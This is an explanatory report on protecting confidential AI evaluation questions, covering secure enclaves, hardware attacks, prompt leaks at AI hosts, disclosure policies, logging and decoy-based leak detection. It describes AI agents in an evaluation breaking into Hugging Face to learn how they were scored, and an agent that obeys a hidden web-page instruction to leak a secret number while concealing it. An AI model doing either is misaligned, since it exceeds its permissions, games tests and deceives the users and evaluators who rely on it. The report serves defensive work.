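Keeping some questions back for the final score protects that score even if developers have fitted their models to the others. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) recommends doing this, after four competitions in which entrants received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden puzzles. The next year's competition drew 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The owner of the chemistry test could use 800 questions for interim scores and keep 200 for a single final score. But a score of 87% on 200 questions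 has a margin of error of nearly 5 points either way, compared with about 2 points on 1,000.

Eventually the owner has to retire questions that have produced too many scores. The WMDP questions cost Li and colleagues at least $48 each, so 1,000 replacements at that rate would cost about $48,000. The verifier also loses a fixed standard. If this year's model scores 870 on the old questions and next year's scores 840 on the new ones, the new questions may be harder. Running both models on both sets would show whether they are, as long as the older model is still available. The owner can publish retired questions on harmless subjects so that outsiders can check the answer key, but it can't publish hazardous chemistry questions, which may still help somebody build a weapon.

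## Whether the hardware, the operator and the host can be trusted

Even if a test's owner limits the results it gives out, somebody could still read the questions on the machine that runs the test. An enclave is meant to prevent that, but its user has to trust the company that made the chip, the company that operates the machine and anyone who can get into the building.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the protection holds only if the cloud company and the chip maker do not collude and the chip's secret numbers stay secret.

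Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) requires the cloud company to guarantee that nobody has stolen the signing key and that the machine measures its software correctly. Even if the company's staff can't log in to a protected machine, they usually have administrative tools that can copy it, shut it down or change its security settings. Limits on those tools are hard for outsiders to verify. Amazon designed its Nitro system to keep staff out entirely. It also promises this in its terms of service, and a third party has checked the design, so Amazon's customers rely on a contract and a human reviewer as well as on the hardware.

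The security firm NCC Group (2025) reached a similar conclusion about Private AI Compute, a Google service that processes users' AI requests. It found that Google had strongly limited the risk of exposing user data "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". NCC Group considered this power unavoidable and knew of no commercially reasonable protection that Google had left out. The service therefore protects users well against a rogue employee, but not against the company. For the owner of an AI test, the company may be the bigger worry, because a developer gains more from seeing the questions than any of its employees.

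In *Move fast, make shit*, an engineer who writes as deeglaze argues that this worry misses the point of enclaves. Customers have to trust their host anyway, deeglaze says, because no system is unbreakable, and a host has no business reason to attack its customers unless somebody forces it to. Deeglaze sees the main use of an enclave as stopping a trusted host from quietly handing over data in response to a secret legal demand. That could matter to a body such as the Singapore AI Safety Institute, which ran its private prompts on an American company's cloud. The argument is weaker when the host also made the model under test, because the host has its own motive to see the test material.

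### The compromises in the Gemini pilot

Google was in that position in the pilot with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which ran on Google's own cloud. Trask and colleagues disclose three compromises.

- The evaluators could not check all the code that ran the model, so they lacked full assurance that it could not copy the prompts out of the enclave. Google judged that replacing the proprietary parts would take too much engineering for a pilot.
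- Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical file, because each build uses Google's private signing keys. Its source code is open, Google publishes the expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the build process.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

The pilot therefore fell short of the paper's design, which calls for reproducible builds and lets each participant check the attestation without a central service.

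The three compromises also make each other worse. Hidden code would matter less if the evaluators could be sure that the operating system blocked every way of sending data out, but they depended on Google for the exact build and for the report that the enclave was running it. In principle, Google could have signed a false report without help from Intel, which made the processor, so the rule that two companies would have to collude did not fully hold. There is no sign that Google cheated, and doing so would have risked its reputation for a small set of prompts.

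The paper does not explain why AVERI accepted the setup despite the unchecked code, or whether the Singapore institute faced the same decision. Four AVERI staff co-wrote the paper, so AVERI at least took part in the disclosure. The choice was defensible for a first trial, because even an imperfect enclave protected the prompts better than Google's API would have.

In Google's announcement, Isaac and colleagues mention none of the three compromises. They write that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", and OpenMined makes the same claim. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that an accident or a curious employee was unlikely to expose the prompts. The evaluators could not rule out deliberate access by Google itself.

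Some of these problems can be fixed. An evaluator could itself check the chip maker's signature, or the parties could rent the enclave from a cloud company with no stake in the score. For Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Google Cloud and Apple built an open-source version of the software that runs on the host machine, so that outsiders can inspect more of what the operator controls.

### Attacks by someone who can reach the machine

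All these checks assume that nobody can extract the chip's secrets. Trask and colleagues write that a cloud company could not recover readable data even by physically inspecting the memory. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a guide to protecting AI systems, goes further by repeating a claim from Vaultody, a company that stores digital assets, that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". Three pieces of research published in autumn 2025 contradict both statements.

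In *Battering RAM*, De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues defeated Intel and AMD protections on servers with an older type of memory. An attacker would need brief access to the server and a device costing about $50. In *WireTap*, Seto and colleagues obtained a key that an Intel server used to sign attestations. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, extended the attacks to servers with newer memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack affected AMD's current protection and Intel's TDX, which encrypted the main memory in the Gemini pilot. It also undermined the attestation of NVIDIA's protected GPUs, which relies on the main processor being genuine. The *TEE.fail* attack requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system, so a stranger could not carry it out alone over the internet.

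A stolen signing key is a greater danger to the owner of the 1,000 hazardous chemistry questions than someone at the data centre reading them. An attacker can extract the key from a server of their own and use it to pass off an ordinary computer as an enclave. The owner would see a valid signature, encrypt the questions for that computer and send them to the attacker. A dishonest developer with such a key could also sign a record of a test that never took place, showing a harmless score of 300.

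Intel and AMD both responded that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it planned no fix for TEE.fail. That leaves the data centre's locks and guards to protect the enclave, and Google controlled those too in the Gemini pilot. The products also fall short of RAND's advice, cited by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, that developers of the most dangerous models should keep the weights in enclaves that resist physical attack.

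Schnabl and colleagues point out that customers can refuse an enclave whose software has a known weakness. That does not help against a stolen key, however, if nobody has noticed the theft. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* makes this point about the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard from the company OPAQUE that keeps a model's weights encrypted until the receiving machine proves that it meets the developer's conditions. The standard could make it easier for a developer to send a model to somebody else's cloud, but a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from the real chip or from a thief who has extracted the key. OPAQUE acknowledges the research on physical attacks and does not claim to have solved the problem.

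Software that passes its own tests does not prove that the hardware is safe. OPAQUE's public test suite runs 91 checks, but it uses invented certificates and skips the GPU's cryptographic verification. OPAQUE says it has separately run the exchange on a real H100 and on protected Intel and AMD servers.

### The November 2026 leaks

Ordinary security failures have so far exposed more data at AI hosting companies than anyone is known to have stolen by attacking a chip. The best evidence comes from an experiment by HD Moore, chief research officer of the security company Dragos. From July to November 2026, his team sent nearly two million prompts to AI providers through OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many model hosts. Each prompt contained a fake password, fake key or unique web link. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, Moore put each of these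 in only one request to one provider, so anyone who used it must have obtained it from that prompt.

Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that attackers had obtained prompts from at least three hosting companies. In the worst case, they took a couple of hundred fake Amazon cloud keys, tried some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests. It also reports that resellers on a marketplace for AI services could read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging tools. Several providers appeared to ignore privacy settings. One planted link turned up in an internal company chat in China, and others were opened months after the only request that contained them.

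UA.News adds that one Chinese AI laboratory's systems opened links from more than half the requests sent to its models between July and October, and from about two-thirds of the requests marked as not to be stored. An opened link shows that a system processed the text, which software might do automatically, but not that the laboratory trained a model on it. A link opened months later is stronger evidence that somebody kept the prompt.

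Moore's team believes the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' prompts too, because the providers handled them alongside the planted ones. That inference is reasonable, but the team did not observe this copying in the experiment. It is also unclear which three providers OpenRouter then removed. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* says neither OpenRouter nor Dragos named them. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* lists Together AI, Phala and Novita. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, says they were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala.

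The companies' own disclosures are more reliable, though nobody has independently confirmed all the details. The first three accounts below come from ENTER.CO and the last from Miller. The final column shows what each would mean for an owner that sends questions only to an enclave it has checked.

| Company | What it disclosed | Period | Would an enclave have protected the questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
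| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a credential, and an outsider downloaded stored samples of prompts | Samples from June and July | Yes, if the enclave kept no readable copies |
| Phala | An attacker broke into a server that handled requests for one model | 21–22 October, possibly until 8 November | Yes, if Phala had used it properly |
| Novita | A routing error sent some requests to MiniMax, the company that made the model | 28 May to 11 November | Yes, because MiniMax could not have decrypted them |
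| NEAR AI | An attacker exploited a flaw in software inside the enclave | 6–8 November | No |

None of these reports mentions stolen test material. Moore's method would probably have missed such a theft, because it detects only thieves who try to use a fake key. Someone who copied the chemistry questions to train a model on them would have no reason to try one.

### Enclaves that failed without an attack on the chip

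Phala and NEAR AI advertise enclaves as a reason to trust them with private prompts. According to Miller, Phala's breached server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers, so the enclave was not protecting it. The attacker also got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the enclave. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had earlier reported similar problems with software left in bypass mode.

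NEAR AI's hardware worked as intended, but the company had not set a password on the administrative functions of its model-serving software. The app maker teemoon, an outside reviewer, had pointed this out in August. In September, teemoon added that only one other program stood between those functions and outside requests, but it missed the flaw in that program that the attacker then used. Teemoon could see most of the danger because the code had been published, but nobody fixed the problems it had reported.

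Outside review has also missed problems entirely. A researcher known as KTibow found that an insider at another provider, Venice, or an intruder on its servers could read answers that were supposed to be encrypted all the way to the customer. Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March, including one by Miller, had missed this. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, in 2025, and of no provider whose bug bounty covers it. WhatsApp did commission a professional audit from Trail of Bits, which found the settings that escaped measurement.

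Two breaches are too few to show that enclave services leak more often than others, and by Miller's estimate such services carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic. A test is also easier to protect than a public service. NEAR AI's enclave accepted requests from strangers around the clock, whereas an enclave for the chemistry test would deal only with the owner and the developer, run for perhaps an hour and shut down.

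The model under test can also be a threat, at least if it is an agent with access to other computers. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts many test datasets. METR linked the intrusion mainly to the agents' efforts to understand how the test was scored.

### How promises and people fail

Isaac and colleagues at Google, however, write that contracts and rules against logging "have long kept external test prompts confidential". This is plausible for formal agreements between large developers and professional evaluators. Moore himself recommends dealing directly with a major provider if a customer cannot run the model on its own machines. But an evaluator usually cannot check whether a developer has kept its word, so the absence of known breaches is weak evidence that contracts work.

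Even a company that means to keep its promise may fail. Novita's routing error lasted more than five months, and a contract would not have revealed it. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) reports that in 2025 an xAI employee accidentally published a key that gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models. GitGuardian, which searches public code for such mistakes, warned the employee on 2 March. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team.

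Such mistakes are common. ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* reports that the security company Wiz examined 50 leading AI companies and found that 65% had exposed genuine keys, passwords or similar secrets on the code-sharing site GitHub. One exposed credential opened about a thousand private models. About half of Wiz's warnings went unanswered or did not reach the company. These leaks were a more direct threat to models than to test questions, but a company that exposes the keys to its own models may not protect an evaluator's prompts any better.

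Attackers can target human reviewers too, as they targeted METR, and reviewers can remember what they read. But a reviewer can notice that an answer key is wrong, and the owner can sue somebody who breaks a contract. If an enclave fails because of a flaw in the chip, the owner may never learn who took the questions. An owner that uses an enclave therefore still has reason to sign a contract with the developer and the cloud company.

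The owner also has to decide where to put the enclave. If the developer hosts it, the developer can reach the machine that holds the questions, and if the owner hosts it, the owner can reach the machine that holds the weights, which few developers would accept after TEE.fail. A host with no interest in the result, such as a national standards institute or an unrelated cloud company, reduces the risk for both sides. Using an enclave there also protects against the host's staff better than the host's promise alone, provided that both sides check the attestation themselves and somebody competent has reviewed the software. For the hazardous chemistry test, the developer's own cloud would be a poor choice, because the developer wants a low score and would control physical access to the questions.

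## How a disclosure policy is written and enforced

A neutral host protects the hazardous chemistry test only if everyone agrees on what the host may run, who receives the result and when the arrangement ends. The owner sets these terms in its disclosure policy. Vague wording causes trouble even among honest people. A developer allowed to "evaluate its model" could reasonably take that to mean one run or a hundred.

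### The fields of a policy

A policy needs eight fields, and it should forbid anything they do not allow.

- The material field lists the exact files and their hashes, so that nobody can argue later about which version a recipient had. Answer keys, scoring rules and transcripts need separate entries because each gives away something different.
- The recipient should be a named person or team. A company's name alone could cover thousands of employees, along with contractors and subsidiaries.
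- The purpose limits what the recipient may do. A regulator may need to read questions to check a score, but that does not entitle it to show them to the developer.
- The mode is the way the recipient gets access, such as a reading room or an enclave.
- The permitted outputs need a precise form. A program can enforce "a whole number from 0 to 100", but it can't enforce "summary results".
- The number of runs should apply to the whole company, and the field should settle whether a run that crashes counts.
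- The expiry field needs one date for the end of access and another for the end of the duty of secrecy, which should last much longer.
- The exceptions field names the people who may depart from the rules and the record they must leave.

FrontierMath shows why the last field matters, because OpenAI can block an auditor's access to a test that its own models take.

### A policy for the chemistry test

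The owner of the 1,000 chemistry questions could write the following policy. The numbers are illustrative.

| Field | Public | Regulator | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | A description with broad topic headings, the commitment, the grading program and three harmless sample questions | A random sample of 59 questions with answers, the full list of topics and the transcripts for those questions | 20 invented questions in the right format, and none of the 1,000 |
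| Recipient | Anyone | Two named chemists with no ties to an AI developer | A named team, for one named version of the model |
| Purpose | Understanding the published score | Deciding whether to believe the score | Measuring the model before release |
| Mode | Publication | Reading room, under contract | Enclave at a host with no stake in the score |
| Permitted outputs | The rounded score, its margin of error and the number of runs | The exact total, the topic scores and written findings that quote no question | The score as a whole percentage |
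| Number of runs | None | One repeat of the final run | Three per model, and ten a year for the whole company |
| Expiry | None | Access ends after 60 days, but the duty of secrecy continues | Approval lapses after 30 days |
| Exceptions | None | Two officers of the owner, jointly and in writing | The same two officers, who must also tell the regulator |

The rules for the developer, the public and the regulator affect one another. The developer can read whatever the public reads, so the owner rounds the published score too. If the regulator published the topic scores, it would undo the limit on the developer's outputs. A regulator that is a public body may receive requests under freedom of information law, as the White House did for its testing framework. A contract can't override such a law, so the owner should find out which exemptions apply before it hands anything over.

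The developer's column is strict and gives a developer little help in repairing its model. Suppose the chemists read the transcripts and find that the model gives useful advice on making a toxic gas. The two officers could grant an exception that lets the chemists describe the weakness to the developer without quoting the question. The officers would record what was disclosed, to whom and why. The policy should set a deadline for such decisions, perhaps one working day, because a dangerous model may already be in use.

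### Choosing a mode

The owner could have sent the questions to the developer's API under contract, which would be cheaper than an enclave. The choice should depend on how much harm exposing the questions would do and how strong a claim the result must support.

If a leak would only contaminate the test, the owner can estimate its cost. Replacing 1,000 questions at the price of the WMDP set would take about $48,000. If a contract with one developer carried a 5% chance of a leak, the expected loss would be $2,400, probably less than the cost of the lawyers' and engineers' time for an enclave. This calculation fails for dangerous questions, because a leak could harm strangers and no payment could reverse that harm. The owner should therefore grade each question separately. If only 50 of the 1,000 are dangerous, it could use a contract for the other 950 and an enclave for the 50.

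Charnock and colleagues consider the reverse problem of how much of a developer's model an outside evaluator should see, and they match access to the strength of the claim. For a minor update or a low-risk model, they think it may be enough to let evaluators send questions and read the replies. A significant jump in ability might call for a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to words, and substantial information about how the company built and tested it. They suggest full access to the internals if the model's abilities change abruptly or the decision to release it depends on the evaluation.

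A description and a commitment are enough for a score that a developer mentions as background. If the developer cites a score of 300 as grounds for releasing a model with fewer safeguards, an independent chemist should read some of the questions, and outsiders should be able to verify that the score belongs to the model on sale. The chemistry test would do great harm if exposed and may have to support a strong claim, so the policy combines an enclave for the developer with a reading room for the regulator. Where no combination is safe enough, the developer should make a weaker claim, as Vishwarupe and colleagues propose.

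A short deadline can rule out the best choice. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluation group Apollo had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Few owners could negotiate an enclave in that time unless they had agreed the terms in advance. A short expiry date causes a similar problem, because an evaluator that finds a fault on the last day has no time to correct it and rerun the test.

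### Before access: contracts and keys

The contract makes each field of the policy a binding duty on the recipient. For the chemistry test, it should forbid training on the questions and on any text derived from them, including paraphrases. It should also bind subcontractors and require the recipient to report a suspected leak within a fixed time. It can set a sum the recipient must pay for a breach, since the owner would struggle to prove in court how much one leaked question had cost. Judges in some countries will not enforce the sum if it looks like a punishment.

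Charnock and colleagues add two practices from other industries. Companies separate duties so that no single employee controls the whole process, and they appoint one person to handle all communication with the evaluator.

Courts can enforce a contract, but usually only after a breach has done its damage. An owner can prevent some breaches by encrypting its files and releasing the key only to software it has approved. The Weight Custody Manifest, which OPAQUE released in September 2026, does this for model weights. According to Help Net Security, the process has four steps.

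1. The protected software asks a key broker, the service that guards the decryption key, for a challenge that works only once.
2. The processor, and the GPU if the developer requires one, produces an attestation. It ties the challenge to a measurement of the running software and to a key for the reply.
3. The broker checks the certificates, the signatures, whether anyone has revoked them, and whether the attestation is fresh.
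4. If everything meets the developer's conditions, the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only that software can open it. If anything fails to match, it sends no key.

Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, said that the standard "protects the model from the customer". An owner could use the same exchange to protect questions from a developer, because encryption works the same way on any file. The broker would enforce several fields of the policy by accepting only the measurement of the agreed test software, refusing requests after the expiry date and releasing one key per run, up to the limit. The owner should run the broker or share control of it with a third party, because whoever controls it can release the key to anyone. Sharing control would extend the dual approval that PySyft already requires for each run.

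The standard is still a developer preview. Its public demonstration runs the broker and the protected software in one ordinary program, with a placeholder key and invented evidence, so it shows how the exchange works but does not protect anything.

A developer that uses the standard can also withdraw access later by having the broker refuse further keys. But software that has already received a key can generally keep using it until it stops running. An owner that wants to interrupt a run would need software that requests a new key every few minutes and shuts down if none arrives.

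### During access: checks on what leaves

Once the test is running, a small program at the enclave's exit can check every output against the policy. It would let only a single whole number from 0 to 100 through to the developer. Such a program is short enough for both sides to read in full.

The policy also needs a rule for when the score is released. If the developer's hidden code could end the run at any second within an hour, its choice among 3,600 possible moments could reveal almost 12 bits about the questions, compared with 6.7 bits for the rounded score. The host can prevent this by releasing every result at a time fixed before the run. The limit on runs needs protection too. If the enclave keeps the count on an ordinary disk, the operator could restore an old copy and get the used runs back, which is another reason to have the broker keep the count.

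This kind of filter can't judge text, so it may miss a transcript that reveals a question in a form no simple rule would recognise. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* that a language model's judgement about what is safe to release doesn't guarantee confidentiality either. Their system, CORDE, instead follows a "Confine or Declare" rule, under which private data stays inside the enclave unless the software has first logged its exact contents, the recipient and the reason for sending it.

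CORDE runs an AI model in one enclave and the log in another. The first enclave releases data only after it sends a declaration to the log and receives confirmation. The software that handles the data labels it with the data owner's identity, and a checking program examines the code in advance for ways to bypass the declaration.

The owner of the data also must know it is reading the right log. A dishonest operator could record disclosures in one log and show the owner another, and each would look valid on its own. CORDE therefore ties the model's enclave to a single log with its own public key, which users check before they send any data. When a user asks for the records, the log signs a fresh random number from the user, along with the number of the latest entry. If that entry is number 37, the user must receive all 37 entries with valid signatures, and a missing entry produces an error.

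Shiina and colleagues demonstrate the system with an invented secret. A user gives an AI agent a confidential reference number and tells it not to share it. Later, the user asks for a café's opening hours. The web page contains a hidden instruction to send the number to another address. The agent obeys, then replies with only the opening hours. The user would not have known about the leak, but the log contains the outgoing request, including the number.

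To measure how much declarations slow an agent down, Shiina and colleagues ran 723 tasks from AppWorld, a test in which agents use simulated apps, on a protected H100 GPU. The average task took 153.66 seconds without declarations and 154.34 seconds with them, an increase of 0.44%. Timed separately, the declarations took 0.8 seconds per task (about 18 declarations of 43 milliseconds each), or 0.52%, so the paper gives the overhead as about 0.5%. The overhead is small mainly because the model is slow. A chemistry test that releases one score would need only one declaration. The team also compared the log with 13,402 requests that the simulated apps had received, and every one matched.

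Shiina and colleagues built CORDE to protect users' prompts. If it were adapted for confidential tests, the test's owner would take the user's place and the developer would receive each declared output. Shiina and colleagues assume that a service provider will not hide secrets in coded outputs, because the log would preserve the evidence and customers might lose trust. That assumption fits this setting badly, because a developer that badly wanted the questions might accept the risk once. CORDE also does not cover timing channels or what recipients do with the data afterwards. Logging does not undo the leak of a dangerous question, so the owner needs the exit filter as well as the log.

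Companies are also working on a common format for such records. Help Net Security's *Linux Foundation takes on TRACE, a hardware-backed runtime evidence specification* (2026) describes TRACE as a signed record of which software ran, under which policies, on what kinds of data and with which tools. OPAQUE developed TRACE with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and has handed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. A common format would let a regulator read records from different clouds with the same tools, but it can't ensure that a host records everything.

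### Why one party's log cannot prove it is complete

Many logs use a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before. If someone changes or removes an entry in the middle, the later hashes no longer match. In the internet draft *Transformation Evidence and Coverage Reconciliation for Auditable Data Disclosure*, a proposal for internet engineers to discuss, Doğru (2026) explains that the chain can't reveal an access that nobody recorded or the removal of entries from its end. If a host deletes the last 5 of 40 entries, the other 35 still verify, and an auditor who has only the log can't tell that any are missing.

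The auditor needs a second record, kept by another party, to find the gap. Doğru compares the log of the gateway, the software that controls access to the data, with activity counters kept by the data store. Suppose the owner keeps 800 chemistry questions for interim scores in one file and 200 for the final score in another. The store's counters show a read of the final file on Tuesday, but the gateway's log for that day lists only the interim file. Doğru's procedure would report the read as activity "observed without receipt".

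The draft forbids calling that result a breach, because a broken log would produce it too. In one case, a three-second difference between the two clocks made a recorded access look like a missing one. The procedure now marks such cases as indeterminate, and doesn't allow anyone to count them as passes or include them in a percentage. If a counter goes backwards, the comparison for the whole period fails, so an attacker who resets the counters causes a visible error.

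The procedure also cannot check whether a developer kept to a limit on runs. It counts one logged access to a file as explaining any number of other reads of that file in the period, because a single legitimate request can cause several reads. The comparison could therefore show that someone had used the final file without permission, but not that a developer had run the test four times when the policy allowed three. The owner would need the broker's count of keys to detect the extra run.

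Doğru acknowledges that the method loses much of its value if one party runs both the gateway and the store, because that party can suppress both accounts. A developer that hosted the chemistry test on its own cloud would be in that position. Under the worked policy, the host keeps the log and the owner keeps the broker's records, so two parties with different interests would have to cooperate to hide a run. Neither record would show that a chemist had copied a question onto paper.

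The log can itself leak the questions. CORDE stores the exact contents of everything it releases, so a log of transcripts would be another copy of the questions. Doğru's records contain only categories, counts and hashes. The owner could keep the full log and publish a cryptographic commitment to each entry, which would prevent later changes without exposing the text.

One engineer wrote the draft, and it has no official standing. Version 07 appeared on 23 August 2026, and the IETF, which sets internet standards, lists a new version dated 19 November on its document page *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*. Internet drafts expire after six months unless someone renews them, so an owner should copy the idea of two independent accounts and not depend on the details.

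### After access: marked copies and leak tests

To help trace leaks, the owner can give each recipient a slightly different copy of the questions. Suppose 20 of the 59 questions for the regulator's chemists each have two equally clear wordings. The owner picks between them at random, separately for each chemist, and records the pattern. The pattern is a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies a copy. If all 20 questions leak and match one chemist's copy, the chance that an innocent chemist's copy would match is 1 in 2^20, or about 1 in a million. If only five of the marked questions leak, the chance is 1 in 32, which is too high for an accusation.

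Paraphrasing a marked copy removes the pattern, and two recipients who compare their copies will find about ten differences and can mix the versions. A match also shows only which copy leaked, not who leaked it, since someone may have stolen the copy from its recipient.

It is harder to detect that a developer has trained a model on leaked material, because the developer need not publish anything. Canary strings help only if they survive in the training data. The owner can instead plant decoys in the answer key. For the chemistry test, it could add 20 four-option questions about substances that don't exist, choose the "correct" letter for each at random, and leave them out of the score. A model that has never seen the key has a one-in-four chance of matching each letter, however much chemistry it knows, so it should match about 5 of the 20. The chance of matching at least 12 is

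P = Σ C(20, k) · (1/4)^k · (3/4)^(20−k), for k from 12 to 20

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 20. This comes to about 0.0009. If the owner treats 12 matches as a sign of a leak, its false-positive rate is therefore 0.09%, or about 1 in 1,070. An owner that tests ten uncontaminated models has nearly a 1% chance of at least one false alarm.

The owner should publish a commitment to the decoy letters before anyone receives the key. Otherwise a developer could object that the owner chose the letters after seeing the model's answers. The regulator's chemists also need to know about any decoys in their sample, or they would report the decoys as errors in the key. A sample of 59 would contain about one decoy on average.

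A low count does not show that nothing leaked. A model that had memorised half the decoys and guessed at the rest would match fewer than 12 about 24% of the time, and the test would miss it. A competent chemist might notice that the substances do not exist and remove those questions before training. The test also fails if a developer wants a low score and trains its model to refuse the whole subject, because the model would then match no decoys.

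### Withdrawing access

When a policy expires or a recipient breaks it, the owner can close accounts, refuse to issue more keys and demand that the recipient delete its copies. These steps don't erase what people have learned. A chemist who has read 59 questions knows what sort of questions the test contains, and could unintentionally hint at them in a new job.

If a model has trained on the test questions, its developer could delete it and train another from clean data, at great expense, or try to remove the knowledge by further training. The test's owner could not easily confirm that further training had worked, because a model that fails to give an answer to one prompt may still give it in response to another. The duty of secrecy therefore has to last longer than access to the questions, and the owner should keep a list of who has read each question so that it can retire the most exposed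 ones first.

### What the law requires

Several laws and codes set rules on redaction and record-keeping in AI safety. They apply to documents that developers write about their own models.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish certain safety documents. A developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. In the published version, it must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as those same concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

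New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. That would have addressed Vishwarupe and colleagues' complaint that outsiders can't repeat the most important tests. Amendments in 2026 made the act similar to California's, including its redaction rule.

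The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give the EU's AI Office a report on each of their riskiest models, unredacted unless national security law requires otherwise. They also agree to publish a summary where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, though they may remove details that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. They must keep records, including descriptions of their tests, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. The code also calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues observe that it does not explain what this means in practice.

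None of these texts sets rules for how an outside owner handles its test material. If a non-profit owns the 1,000 chemistry questions, the texts do not require it to publish them, justify keeping them secret or store them for any length of time. SB 53's rule on explaining redactions would apply to a developer's published account of the test, but not to the non-profit's own files.

The EU code could still lead a developer to pass some of the questions to the AI Office. Under the code, the developer's report to the Office should include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which a developer that had received the questions through its API could supply. Five samples would be weak evidence of the test's quality, since they would have only a 23% chance of including a faulty question if 5% were faulty. The owner's contract should specify whether the developer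 may supply the samples or must refer the AI Office to the owner. If the test ran in an enclave, the developer would have no questions to pass on.

An outside owner has to rely mainly on contracts and on general law, such as copyright and trade secret law. A written policy also helps with trade secret claims, because US and EU law protect only information that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. An owner that had sent its questions to every developer without conditions would find it hard to convince a court that it had taken such steps.
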